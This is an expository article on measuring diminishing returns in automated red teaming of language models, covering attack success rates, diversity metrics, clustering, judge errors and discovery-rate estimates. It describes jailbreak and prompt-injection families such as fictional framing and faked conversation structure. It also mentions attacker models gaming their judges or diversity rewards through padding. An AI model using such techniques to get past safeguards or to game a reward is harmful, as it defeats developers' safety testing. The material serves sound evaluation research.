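# Diminishing returns from generating more automated adversarial prompts

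## How automated adversarial testing works and what "more prompts" can mean

Before releasing a language model, developers try to make it misbehave. This practice is called red teaming, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in the second *International AI Safety Report* as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. In automated adversarial testing, a program, usually another language model, writes the test prompts. It can produce hundreds of thousands of them in a run and could always produce more. The number of prompts doesn't show whether the extra ones uncover new kinds of failure or the same few kinds in different words.

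Most of the literature covers two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards and elicit harmful content, such as instructions for building a weapon. A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions from an untrusted source, against the intent of its developer or user. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) reads while working for someone else. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, attribute the difference between jailbreaks and indirect injections to who controls the input. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, so the model only has to refuse, but the user is innocent in an indirect injection, so the model has to ignore the planted text and still finish the task.

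### The testing loop

The basic procedure comes from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). An attacker model writes a prompt, and the target model, the one under test, answers it. A judge decides whether the answer is a failure, and the tester keeps the prompts that caused failures.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts that the judge marks as successful. Many papers instead compute the rate over attack goals, the specific misbehaviours the tester is trying to elicit, and count a goal as reached if any of many attempts worked. The two rates can differ greatly for the same run.

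In the simplest version of the loop, the attacker gets no feedback. It keeps drawing prompts from one fixed probability distribution, so "more prompts" just means more draws. A prompt with almost no probability under that distribution will almost never turn up, even in a long run.

Many current systems also use the result of each prompt to guide the next one. In *GPT-Red*, an account of OpenAI's automated attacker, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared an attacker that made independent tries with one that worked in sequence and could see how the target had responded to each earlier try. With equal numbers of queries to the target, the sequential attacker succeeded on more problems, and its lead was clearest when the number of queries was large.

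Systems also differ in what they keep from one round to the next. According to *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), some keep prompts or a trained attacker, some keep an archive of attacks, and others keep strategies or whole attack families. An attack family is a group of prompts that work by the same method, even if they are worded differently. A search that keeps only its most successful prompts will tend to write more prompts like them, so the choice of what to keep affects how much is gained by generating more prompts.

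The judge can be a short program, a trained classifier or a language model. When the target is an agent, a program can often check whether it took the forbidden action. Harmful text is harder to score. *AutoRISE* (2026), a system that evolves jailbreak strategies, uses three language models from different companies as judges and counts a success only when at least two of them agree. A judge that is too quick to count attacks as successful inflates the number of failures, and one with blind spots can miss whole kinds of failure. *AMT-X* (2026) acknowledges another problem in its own design. The same scores guide the attacker and determine success, so the attacker may learn to exploit quirks of the judge rather than weaknesses of the target. Generating more prompts would then also produce more of these false successes.

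### Two early collections

Perez and colleagues ran the loop on a chatbot built from Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker, also Gopher, generated half a million distinct questions from a one-line instruction to list questions to ask someone. A classifier classified 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, which gave 18,444 failing test cases.

That figure counts prompts. The team also sorted the failing questions into 100 clusters by the similarity of their words, and some clusters plainly consisted of variations on one idea, such as what you would do if there were no consequences. The team chose the number 100 in advance, so it doesn't measure how many kinds of failure there were. They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, and pushed the share of offensive replies above 40%. In that run, 78%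 of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker had settled on one premise that worked, an early case of what researchers now call mode collapse.

The same experiment also provides some support for generating many prompts. Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 did not occur in an existing dataset of attacks by paid human testers. Perez and colleagues still cautioned that the method would not find every failure, and they recommended it as a complement to manual testing.

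Later that year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) reported on a large human red-teaming effort at Anthropic in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They had 324 crowdworkers talk with models of several sizes and try to get harmful output from them, and they released 38,961 attacks. These hand-written attacks were also repetitive. About 50 of the workers wrote some 80% of them. Workers were paid per completed task, and some reused a template that asked for an insulting term, changing only the term's subject and first letter each time.

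The released dataset of 38,961 attacks contained none that asked a model to play a malevolent character, although the staff had found in informal testing that this worked well. It also contained no attempts to obtain harmful code, although the models had trained partly on Python. Ganguli and colleagues suspected that more domain experts, or a hint in the instructions, might have produced such attacks. Both changes differ from collecting more attacks from the same people.

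Reviewers often disagreed about how well an attack had worked. When they re-rated a sample of 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no.

### Attempts, goals and families

A tester can raise the number of prompts by making more attempts at one goal, adding goals, or adding attack families. Reports of "thousands of attacks" seldom distinguish among these. *AutoRISE* starts with nine attack techniques and eight categories of harm, which makes 72 pairings. A total of 72,000 prompts could mean 1,000 for each pairing or all 72,000 for one.

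More attempts at one goal raise the chance that at least one succeeds, which matters because a real attacker can also try again. But once one has succeeded, further attempts add nothing new unless the tester also cares how they succeed. If the tester counts failures only by goal, a million attempts at one goal can yield at most one distinct failure.

Adding goals produces very uneven results. Perez and colleagues changed the subject of their questions to personal information and kept the method the same. Out of 100,000 questions about phone numbers, 3,206 drew a reply containing a phone number. The same method produced 11,683 replies with email addresses, 1,006 with US social security numbers, and only one with a home address, which was apparently invented. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the number of prompts. The low count for home addresses is also useful, as some evidence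 that the chatbot was at low risk of that failure under plain questioning.

Adding families changes how the attack works but not its goal, and a large number of attempts can mislead if too few of them use an effective family. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Google DeepMind's safety report. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of test scenarios after 150 attempts, but in only 36% when the testers confined the attacker to a single family, which fakes the structure of a conversation. The unconfined attacker could also use that family but evidently did not use it enough, so more attempts with the same mixture would have been a slow way to learn about the weakness.

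New families are not guaranteed to produce successful attacks either. Damianakis and Psounis built a tool that works through a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, and 54 of them never appeared in a successful attack on the open model Qwen3.6-35B. Some of the 54 may work in scenarios where the tool never tried them, because it stops working on a scenario after its first success.

### Diminishing returns and saturation

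A discovery curve plots the number of distinct failures found against the prompts, queries or computing time used. Returns diminish when each further prompt is expected to add fewer distinct failures than the one before. Saturation is the stronger condition in which the curve has gone flat and more prompts add almost nothing. People often confuse the two, but they call for different decisions, because a search with diminishing returns can still find new failures, though each takes more prompts to find than the last.

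Damianakis and Psounis found both saturation and diminishing returns without saturation, using one target and one budget. They allowed up to 529 attempts per scenario on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks, and counted how many of the 34 techniques in their catalogue succeeded at least once (the 132 constructions are finer divisions of these). One search kept reworking a strong ready-made injection. It saturated at 20 techniques, all of which had succeeded by attempt 100. The other search swept through the catalogue. It had succeeded with 24 techniques by attempt 100 and 31 by the end, so the later attempts added seven more, but at a much slower pace.

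The ranking reverses when the two are compared by attack success rate (ASR). The saturated search broke 67.0% of the scenarios and the sweep broke 42.9%. A developer who tracked only ASR would have picked the saturated search without seeing that it had stopped finding new techniques.

Where a curve flattens also depends on the search and the way results are counted. The first search levelled off at 20 techniques, but the sweep found at least 11 more. No search could score above 34, because the catalogue lists only 34 techniques.

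### Two expectations, and the budget that hangs on them

Wallace and colleagues broadly expect scale to keep exposing new failures. They trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as OpenAI had used for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models, and they hope for a "flywheel" in which each hardened model forces the next attacker to find better attacks. Some of their evidence fits this expectation. The more complex attacks emerged only late in training, after simpler ones had stopped working. In a test on ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept succeeding. The stall matters as much as the success, because both attackers were using more and more tokens and GPT-5.5 was gaining almost nothing from them.

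The opposing view is that generating more prompts mostly produces more attacks from known families. The clearest recent evidence comes from He and colleagues, who used two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model. PISmith produced 7,132 working injections and RL-Hammer 4,282. They then retrained the model separately on each collection to resist such attacks, and tested both versions against three kinds of attack not seen in training. The most successful of these hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on the smaller one. He and colleagues attribute this at least partly to repetition, because by their measure both collections stopped adding new strategies early on.

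The test was small. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, calculates that the percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and the team had chosen those 40 because simple attacks already worked on them. The larger collection did worse in three of four set-ups and slightly better in the fourth. The results show that a larger collection of successful attacks is not necessarily better, but they are too limited to show how often it is worse.

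A developer can give its existing attacker more computing time, try a different search method, or use human testers. Computing time is cheap per prompt. The full sweep by Damianakis and Psounis made 305,400 calls to its target and used 96 hours of GPU time. People cost more. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against injection, seven experts worked 144 hours for about $20,000 and submitted 2,894 strategies, of which 386 succeeded against at least one model, or roughly $52 per working attack. Prompts are not interchangeable, so the developer also needs to know the price of the next distinct failure, which rises without limit as the curve saturates, even if each prompt is cheap. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related measure, unique confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time.

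Changing how a system searches for prompts can matter more than running the search longer. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, another testing system, in which a search that only refined known successes had a higher attack success rate than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer unique vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

Human testers are useful mainly because they may find families of attack that automated search doesn't cover. GPT-Red beat human testers on a set of injection scenarios from a 2025 competition, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would not consider. Companies still pay people to look for them. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the security firm relaunched its public attack contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes.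 Gray Swan also trained its own automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from the contest, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model that its developers had Shade test. Once a person discovers a new family of attack, developers can add it to an automated attacker's repertoire, so that its next hundred thousand prompts come from a wider distribution.

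## How distinct failures are counted

The number of prompts needed to find another distinct failure depends on the rule for deciding when two failures are different. If a tester counts every new wording, the count rises for as long as the attacker keeps writing, but if the tester counts only attack families, it may stop rising after the first hundred prompts of the same run.

Five successful prompts are enough to show the difference. A harmless recipe stands in here for the forbidden content:

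1. Write a story where a chef reveals the recipe.
2. In my novel, one cook tells another how it's made.
3. Draft a film scene: grandmother teaches her secret dish.
4. Imagine two bakers on stage, comparing their methods aloud.
5. Translate the recipe into French.

The first four prompts wrap the request in fiction, and the fifth asks for the content in another form. In the list of seven attack families used in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the first four belong to "hypothetical framing" and the fifth to "format transformation". A tester who counts wordings records a new failure at every prompt, so the discovery curve is a straight line. If the tester counts families instead, only the first and fifth prompts add a new failure.

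### Measures of wording

The simplest measures look for repeated phrases. *Loyal Agents* (2026) defines distinct-n as the share of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that are different from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The five prompts contain 37 two-word sequences, of which 36 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.97 out of 1. The only repeated pair, "the recipe", occurs in prompts 1 and 5, which use different methods.

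Self-BLEU builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation for how many n-grams a text shares with a set of reference texts. It takes each prompt in turn, uses all the others as the references, and averages the results:

self-BLEU = (1/N) × Σ BLEU(prompt i, all the other prompts)

A low self-BLEU score means varied wording. The usual version counts matching sequences of one to four words and gives zero if any of these lengths has no match. The five prompts share no three-word sequence, so their self-BLEU is 0. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses 1 − self-BLEU as its main diversity score, for consistency with earlier red-teaming work. On that scale the five prompts would score 1, the maximum.

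Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, note that measures such as distinct-n capture only surface variation. Another weakness of distinct-n as a measure of discovery is that it tends to fall as a collection grows, because common word pairs recur, even if the attacker's mix of methods stays the same.

### Measures of meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two of these lists and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The most common measure of diversity averages the distance over all pairs of prompts:

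mean pairwise distance = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs

Suppose the similarity is 0.8 between any two of the fictional prompts and 0.3 between each of them and the translation request. Six pairs have a distance of 0.2 and four have a distance of 0.7, so the mean distance is 0.40. That figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't correspond to any number of failures.

Friedman and Dieng (2022) point out in *The Vendi Score* that average dissimilarity becomes less sensitive as diversity increases. With m equally common and completely unrelated families, the mean distance in a large sample is about 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two families, 0.9 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. The curve would therefore level off even if an attacker kept finding new families at a steady rate, and a tester could mistake this for saturation.

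Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections in which they varied one thing at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items fell into them, or how far apart the categories were. Several alternatives beat mean pairwise distance on all three. Graph entropy, which links the texts into a network and measures its structure, did best overall. The collections consisted of simulated points and texts sorted by Wikipedia topic. The ranking may not carry over to attack methods, because two attacks can share a topic but use different methods, or share a method but cover different topics.

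Prompt length also affects the distance. Before Tava trained an attacker, the shortest third of its prompt pairs had a mean distance of 0.24 to 0.26, and the longest third about 0.20. Training made the prompts up to twice as long. Tava's Attack Diversity Retention, which divides the distance after training by the distance before, showed a loss of 37–39% across three training runs. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the loss was 28–32%.

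Embedding distance fell by nearly the same amount in all three runs, but the mix of attack families differed considerably. At the end, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successful attacks in the first run but 32% in the third, where three other families made up between 17% and 30% each. Part of this mismatch may arise because the distances cover all valid attacks, while the family shares cover only successful ones. The family labels are also rough, because a program assigned each attack to the family description with the most similar embedding, and an attack that combined several techniques still got one label.

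### Clusters and their thresholds

Clustering turns similarities into a count. A typical greedy method goes through the attacks one at a time and starts a new cluster whenever an attack's similarity to every existing cluster is below a chosen threshold. At any threshold between 0.3 and 0.8, the five prompts form two clusters, which matches the number of families. Above 0.8 they form five clusters, and below 0.3 they form one. Real similarities are less neatly separated, so a wide range of thresholds seldom gives the same count.

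Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, show how much the clustering method matters. They had several attackers write 1,024 prompts each and counted "unique attacks" among the successful ones. Stable-GFlowNet is their own attacker, and GFlowNet is the older method that it modifies; both aim to produce attacks in proportion to their reward. Jailbreak-R1 is an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, Rainbow Teaming fills a grid of topics and attack styles, and in-context learning simply gives a model examples to follow. The appendix compares three ways of clustering the same successes:

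| Attacker | Successful prompts | Greedy | HDBSCAN | Louvain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 29 | 23 | 3 | 21 |
| GFlowNet | 962 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 79 | 78 | 8 | 78 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 38 | 33 | 5 | 33 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 976 | 107 | 81 | 88 |

Rainbow Teaming's 38 successes amount to 33 unique attacks or 5, depending on the clustering method. HDBSCAN forms clusters from dense groups and can leave isolated points out of every cluster, so it gives low counts to an attacker whose few successes are all different. Louvain clustering finds communities in a network of similar attacks. The choice of method can also reverse a ranking. Jailbreak-R1 has far more unique attacks than GFlowNet under greedy clustering (78 to 15) but fewer under HDBSCAN (8 to 18). Stable-GFlowNet ranks first under all three methods, which is better evidence for it than the result from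 any one method. However, its wording is much more repetitive than Jailbreak-R1's, with a self-BLEU of 0.64 against 0.07.

The greedy counts use a similarity threshold of 0.7. As Kwon and colleagues raised the threshold, the two GFlowNet attackers kept gaining clusters, while most of the others levelled off early. They attribute the levelling off to a limited set of templates. At least some of it has a simpler explanation, which is that an attacker can't have more clusters than successes. Jailbreak-R1 had 79 successes and 78 clusters at 0.7, so it could gain at most one more.

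The 38 successes are 3.7% of 1,024 prompts, but the main results give Rainbow Teaming an attack success rate of 66.11%. The two percentages can't both be the share of those prompts that succeeded.

### Categories, evenness and Simpson's index

A tester with a list of categories can ask how many of them contain at least one success:

coverage = categories with a success / all categories

The five prompts cover two of Tava's seven families, a coverage of 0.29. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* shows why coverage is worth reporting alongside a raw count. Its full system found 47 vulnerabilities across six categories of threat. Without a rule requiring broad coverage, it still found 44, but all in two categories. However, coverage does not increase when a failure fits none of the categories, or when a category that already has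 one failure gets a second, however different the two are.

Two indices from ecology describe how evenly successes are spread. If p is the share of successes in each category and K is the number of categories, then:

Shannon evenness = −Σ p ln p / ln K

Simpson's index = 1 − Σ p²

Simpson's index is the chance that two successes drawn at random (with replacement) belong to different categories. The five prompts split 0.8 to 0.2, so the index is 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32. Their evenness is 0.26 if K covers all seven families and 0.72 if it covers only the two that occurred, so evenness means little unless the tester states K. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) explains that Shannon's measure responds more to rare categories and Simpson's to the dominant ones.

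Neither evenness nor Simpson's index depends on how many failures there are. In *Ruby Teaming*, Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024) used both to compare their system with Rainbow Teaming, which it extends with a memory of earlier prompts. Ruby Teaming scored 0.95 for evenness and 0.90 on Simpson's index, against 0.89 and 0.87 for Rainbow Teaming. The published success rates imply that Ruby Teaming had 81 successes spread across ten of the 11 categories, and Rainbow Teaming had 59 across nine. A search with only 11 successes, one in each category, would have beaten both systems on both indices.

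The indices also use kinds of harm, such as privacy violations or hate, as their categories, so they don't measure variety of method. An attacker that used one trick in every category would score well. The design also limits how uneven the results can be, because the archive has room for only ten successes in each category.

The choice of what to categorise changed the conclusion in the ASPIRE tests, in which He and colleagues ran their system with four attacker models. They measured evenness separately for injection methods and for consequences, such as an unauthorised payment or a stolen password. All four models scored between 0.77 and 0.79 for methods, but their scores for consequences ranged from 0.59 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The method scores alone would not have shown that Flash-Lite, the weaker model, concentrated on a few kinds of damage.

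### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to give an effective number of different items without needing a list of categories. The tester chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items, and puts the similarities of all N items into an N × N table, K. The score comes from the eigenvalues λ of K/N, which are numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the similarity is concentrated:

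Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The score is N if all N items are completely dissimilar and 1 if they are all identical. Ten equally common and unrelated families score 10 and twenty score 20, so the score doesn't level off as mean pairwise distance does.

The Vendi score still depends on the similarity function. For the five prompts, it is 5 if similarity means sharing a three-word sequence, 2.5 with the embedding similarities assumed above, and 1.65 if two prompts have similarity 1 when they belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. The last figure is below 2 because one family has four of the five prompts.

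This sensitivity to proportions makes the Vendi score a poor choice for a discovery curve. If 99 prompts come from one family and one comes from another, the score is 1.06, even though there are two families. If the attacker keeps repeating its most common method, the score can fall while the number of known failures stays the same or rises. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a set of measures that give different weights to rare and common items. A tester who cares about rare failures can pick a measure that gives them more weight, and should report which one they used.

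### How an attacker can game the measure

Weak measures do more damage when developers use them as rewards, since training tends to find the easiest way to earn a reward. An attacker rewarded for textual difference can change letter case or add irrelevant text while still using the same method.

Two exact copies of a ten-word prompt have a distinct-2 of 0.5. If the attacker writes one copy in capitals and the program treats capitals as different letters, the score rises to 1. Converting everything to lower case prevents this, but the attacker can also add thirty different, unrelated words to each copy. The two prompts then have 69 different word pairs out of 78, and a score of 0.88. Padding also changes the prompts' embeddings, so a reward for embedding distance has the same problem to some degree. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that more diverse embeddings don't necessarily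 mean more varied attack styles or types of harm. Its system instead rewards the attacker for reaching specified goals.

Filters for near-duplicates are of limited help because paraphrases of a single template can easily fall below the similarity threshold. Tava treated two attacks as near-duplicates if their similarity exceeded 0.95, and only 13–21% of attacks met that standard after training. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026), which measures variety among harmful replies, also uses a stronger language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how much the replies differ in strategy. Padding should distort this rating less than it distorts a count of phrases, but the count of distinct failures then depends on a second judge that makes its own errors.

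### How judge errors create false novelty

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out how a judge's errors affect the success rate. If α is the true rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly passes, then:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When real successes are rare, most of the successes a judge records can be false. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 very different prompts, of which ten succeed, all by the same method. A judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05 will record about nine real successes and 50 false ones. The nine real ones form one cluster, but the false ones could form as many as 50 because their prompts have nothing in common. Counting only distinct failures therefore makes the error worse, since it merges the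 real successes into one while leaving the varied false ones separate.

False successes also continue indefinitely, at about 50 per thousand prompts in this example, so the discovery curve keeps rising after the attacker has found every real failure it can.

Judges also make more mistakes on some attacks than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that certain hallucinated replies lead commonly used judges to record false successes. They suggest that attacks using strings of nonsense characters may provoke more of these replies, which would inflate the attacks' success rates. In another case they cite, a judge counted replies containing only an end-of-text marker as successes.

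The count of unique attacks can depend heavily on the judge. When Kwon and colleagues replaced Llama Guard 3 with ShieldGemma, Jailbreak-R1's average count fell by over two-thirds, from 75 to 23, while Stable-GFlowNet's fell from 134 to 107. These results don't show which judge was right.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) often fail to support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the population of attack goals, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success. They consider two ASRs comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR accurately measures its own probability (measurement validity).

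Their main example of incoherence concerns two jailbreaking methods that an earlier study tested on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. One method, which varies the settings used to generate replies, scored 0.89, and the other, which adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt, scored 0.31. But the first method drew 392 replies for each goal and needed only one to succeed, while the second got a single reply. Even a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The two scores therefore measure different things, and statistical testing can't make them comparable.

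Simply repeating a request can account for much of the success of an apparently sophisticated attack. The team sent 160 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier evaluation of the same model scored 88% over about 50 tries. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap is approximate.

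Even if both methods get the same number of tries, the results can be invalid, for example because the requests are not clearly harmful. Of ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in that earlier evaluation, the team found only one where complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high attack success rate on such a set is weak evidence about a model's safety.

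The judge can also distort a comparison even when it is equally accurate on both sides. In one of the paper's calculations, two models each have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the expected measured ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. The paper recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target model and each attack method.

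They don't apply these demands to all red teaming. One confirmed failure proves that the failure is possible, whatever the attack success rate. The difficulty arises when someone compares counts of distinct failures, just as it does with success rates. Counts made with different budgets, embeddings or thresholds estimate different quantities.

### What a sound count needs

The tester should decide what counts as one vulnerability before the search starts. He et al. count each combination of consequence, injection method and environment (the place where the attacker plants the text, such as an email or a calendar) as one vulnerability if at least one test of it succeeded. ASPIRE's two partial searches found 24 and 81 unique vulnerabilities by this definition. The definition is clear, but the count can grow quickly. One method that works in five environments for four consequences counts as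 20 vulnerabilities. This is useful for mapping an agent's exposure, but a developer who wants to know how many different defences to build would do better to count methods.

A study that counts clusters of failures should state its embedding model, clustering method and threshold, and report results at several thresholds. A conclusion that holds at only one threshold is probably an artifact of that setting.

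Each success needs to be confirmed before it is counted. ASPIRE confirms a vulnerability only if its rule-based checks show that the harmful consequence occurred and the record of the agent's actions links that consequence to the planted text. Repeating the attack is a useful further test, and *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports how often a vulnerability can be triggered again in independent trials.

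People should then check whether a sample of the attacks succeeded and whether those counted as different really are. In the same work, experts audit a sample from across the results to estimate false positives. Tava had no human audit and acknowledges that the number of templates in use therefore remains unknown. One reviewer isn't enough, because reviewers in Anthropic's 2022 study agreed poorly on whether an attack had worked. At least two people should label the same attacks independently, and the tester should publish how often they agreed.

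## What probability theory predicts about the rate of new discoveries

Once a tester has chosen a rule for counting failures, probability theory can predict how quickly the count will rise. The simplest model treats the attacker as a fixed generator, where each prompt belongs to attack family i with probability pᵢ, regardless of earlier prompts. This is like drawing coloured balls from an urn with replacement, where each colour is a family and the tester finds a family when its colour first appears.

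To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every prompt succeeds. (If only one in ten did, the same discoveries would take about ten times as many prompts.) One prompt misses family i with probability 1 − pᵢ, so n prompts all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n. Subtracting this from one gives the chance that the family has turned up at least once. Adding these chances over all families gives the expected number found:

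S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n]

One more prompt is expected to add:

S(n + 1) − S(n) = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^n

Each term multiplies the chance that a family is still missing by the chance that the next prompt belongs to it. The first chance shrinks with every prompt, so the expected gain must fall. A fixed generator therefore always has diminishing returns, even if nothing is wrong with it.

### An example with five families

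Suppose a generator produces five families with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001.

| Prompts (n) | Expected families found, S(n) | Chance that the next prompt is from a new family |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.68 | 1 in 19 |
| 100 | 3.69 | 1 in 220 |
| 1,000 | 4.63 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 10,000 | 5.00 | 1 in 22 million |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds about one family until all are found, because of how the probabilities are spaced. A family with probability p usually turns up after about 1/p prompts, so the curve's value at n prompts is roughly the number of families with probability above 1/n. The two rarest families here are each about ten times rarer than the one before, so each takes about ten times as many prompts to find. If the five families were equally likely, ten prompts would find 4.46 of them on average, and a hundred would almost certainly find all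 five.

Most of the budget goes on repeats. Of the first 1,000 prompts, about 990 belong to the three commonest families.

### Long tails

The curve flattens in this example because the generator has only five families. Suppose instead that it has infinitely many, with the second a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and the i-th 1/i² as common. S(n) is then about 1.4 times the square root of n. The expected number of families found is about 4 after 10 prompts, 13 after 100, 43 after 1,000 and 138 after 10,000. Returns still diminish, but the curve never goes flat. After 10,000 prompts, the chance that the next one is from a new family is still about 1 in 145.

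The real number of attack families is certainly more than five. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of the research literature, counted 2,521 distinct groups of attacks, which it treats as a lower bound. Its taxonomy has 507 finest-level categories, including 106 documented attack types that none of the audited papers mentioned. But the whole field produced these attacks, and a single generator may be able to produce only a few of them. The count also doesn't show how likely each group is, and those probabilities determine the shape of the curve.

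Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model the search for software vulnerabilities with a discovery rate that falls as a power of the number of attempts:

discoveries per attempt = C × n^(−α)

C sets the initial rate, and α describes how quickly new discoveries become harder. The total number of discoveries grows as n^(1−α) without leveling off if α is below 1, but approaches a ceiling if α is above 1. The 1/i² generator has an α of 0.5.

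Based on earlier experiments, Lohn and Jackson use an α of 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it large numbers of randomly altered inputs. They use an α of about 0.4 for the participants, as a group, in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. When α is 0.4, ten times as many attempts produce about four times as many discoveries. When α is 2, the first ten attempts produce 90% of everything the search will ever find. Lohn and Jackson conclude that scaling up computing power makes sense only while the searcher is creative enough to keep finding new vulnerabilities at a worthwhile rate.

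Unlike a fixed generator, the bug bounty crowd changes as people join, leave and learn, so the low α may partly reflect those changes. Lohn and Jackson also acknowledge that real software can't have infinitely many vulnerabilities, so even the crowd's curve must flatten eventually.

### Estimating what is still missing

A tester doesn't know the probabilities, but can estimate what is missing from how often each family has turned up so far. The best-known method is the Good–Turing estimate. I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025). If f₁ is the number of families seen exactly once in n successes, then:

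chance that the next success is from a new family ≈ f₁ / n

This follows from the formula for the gain. The expected number of families seen exactly once is Σ n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), because any of the n successes could be the single appearance. Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is the expected gain from the nth success. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, uses the same identity and notes that this ratio lags by one draw. The lag hardly matters when n is large.

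The Chao1 estimate, which comes from ecology, gives the number of unseen families. It also uses f₂, the number seen exactly twice:

unseen families ≈ f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Suppose 200 successes fall into 12 families, of which four have appeared once and two have appeared twice. The Good–Turing estimate is 4/200, so about one in 50 of the next successes should come from a new family. Chao1 gives 4²/(2 × 2), or four unseen families, for a total of 16.

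*The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies Chao1 to collections of music, explains that the estimate requires no assumption about how common each species is, but gives only a lower bound. The tester in the example has therefore found at most about three-quarters of the families, and the true share can be much lower. After 10,000 successes from the 1/i² generator, about 69 families will have appeared once and 17 twice. Chao1 then suggests about 140 unseen families, when there are infinitely many. Good–Turing is more accurate on the same data. It estimates the chance that the next success belongs to a new family as 69/10,000, which is almost exactly the true chance of 1 in 145.

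Nobody appears to have published a Good–Turing or Chao1 estimate for attacks on language models, but researchers have applied Good–Turing to other questions about these models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it to analyse models' errors about facts that are rare in their training data. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to estimate how many theorems a model has learned but not yet output.

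Studies of attacks use related measures, but these don't estimate what hasn't been found. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) plots the probability that an attack goal has been reached against the number of strategies tried, and uses the area under this curve to compare how early different systems succeed. This is a discovery curve for goals rather than families. In the ASPIRE tests, He and colleagues correct Simpson's index for small-sample bias, but that index mainly reflects common categories, whereas the two estimates depend on rare ones.

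The estimates would take little work to add, since a tester who has already sorted successes into families needs only f₁, f₂ and n. They could also help divide a budget among generators. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) uses a Good–Turing estimate for each of several generators to decide which one to query next.

### Limits of the estimates

Both estimates depend on what counts as a new family. If a tester counts every wording as a new family, f₁ equals n and Good–Turing predicts that the next success is certain to be new. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate to other kinds of model output. It groups items by wording, which leaves some paraphrases separate, so it treats its results as upper bounds. Judge errors have a similar effect, because varied false successes look like families seen once.

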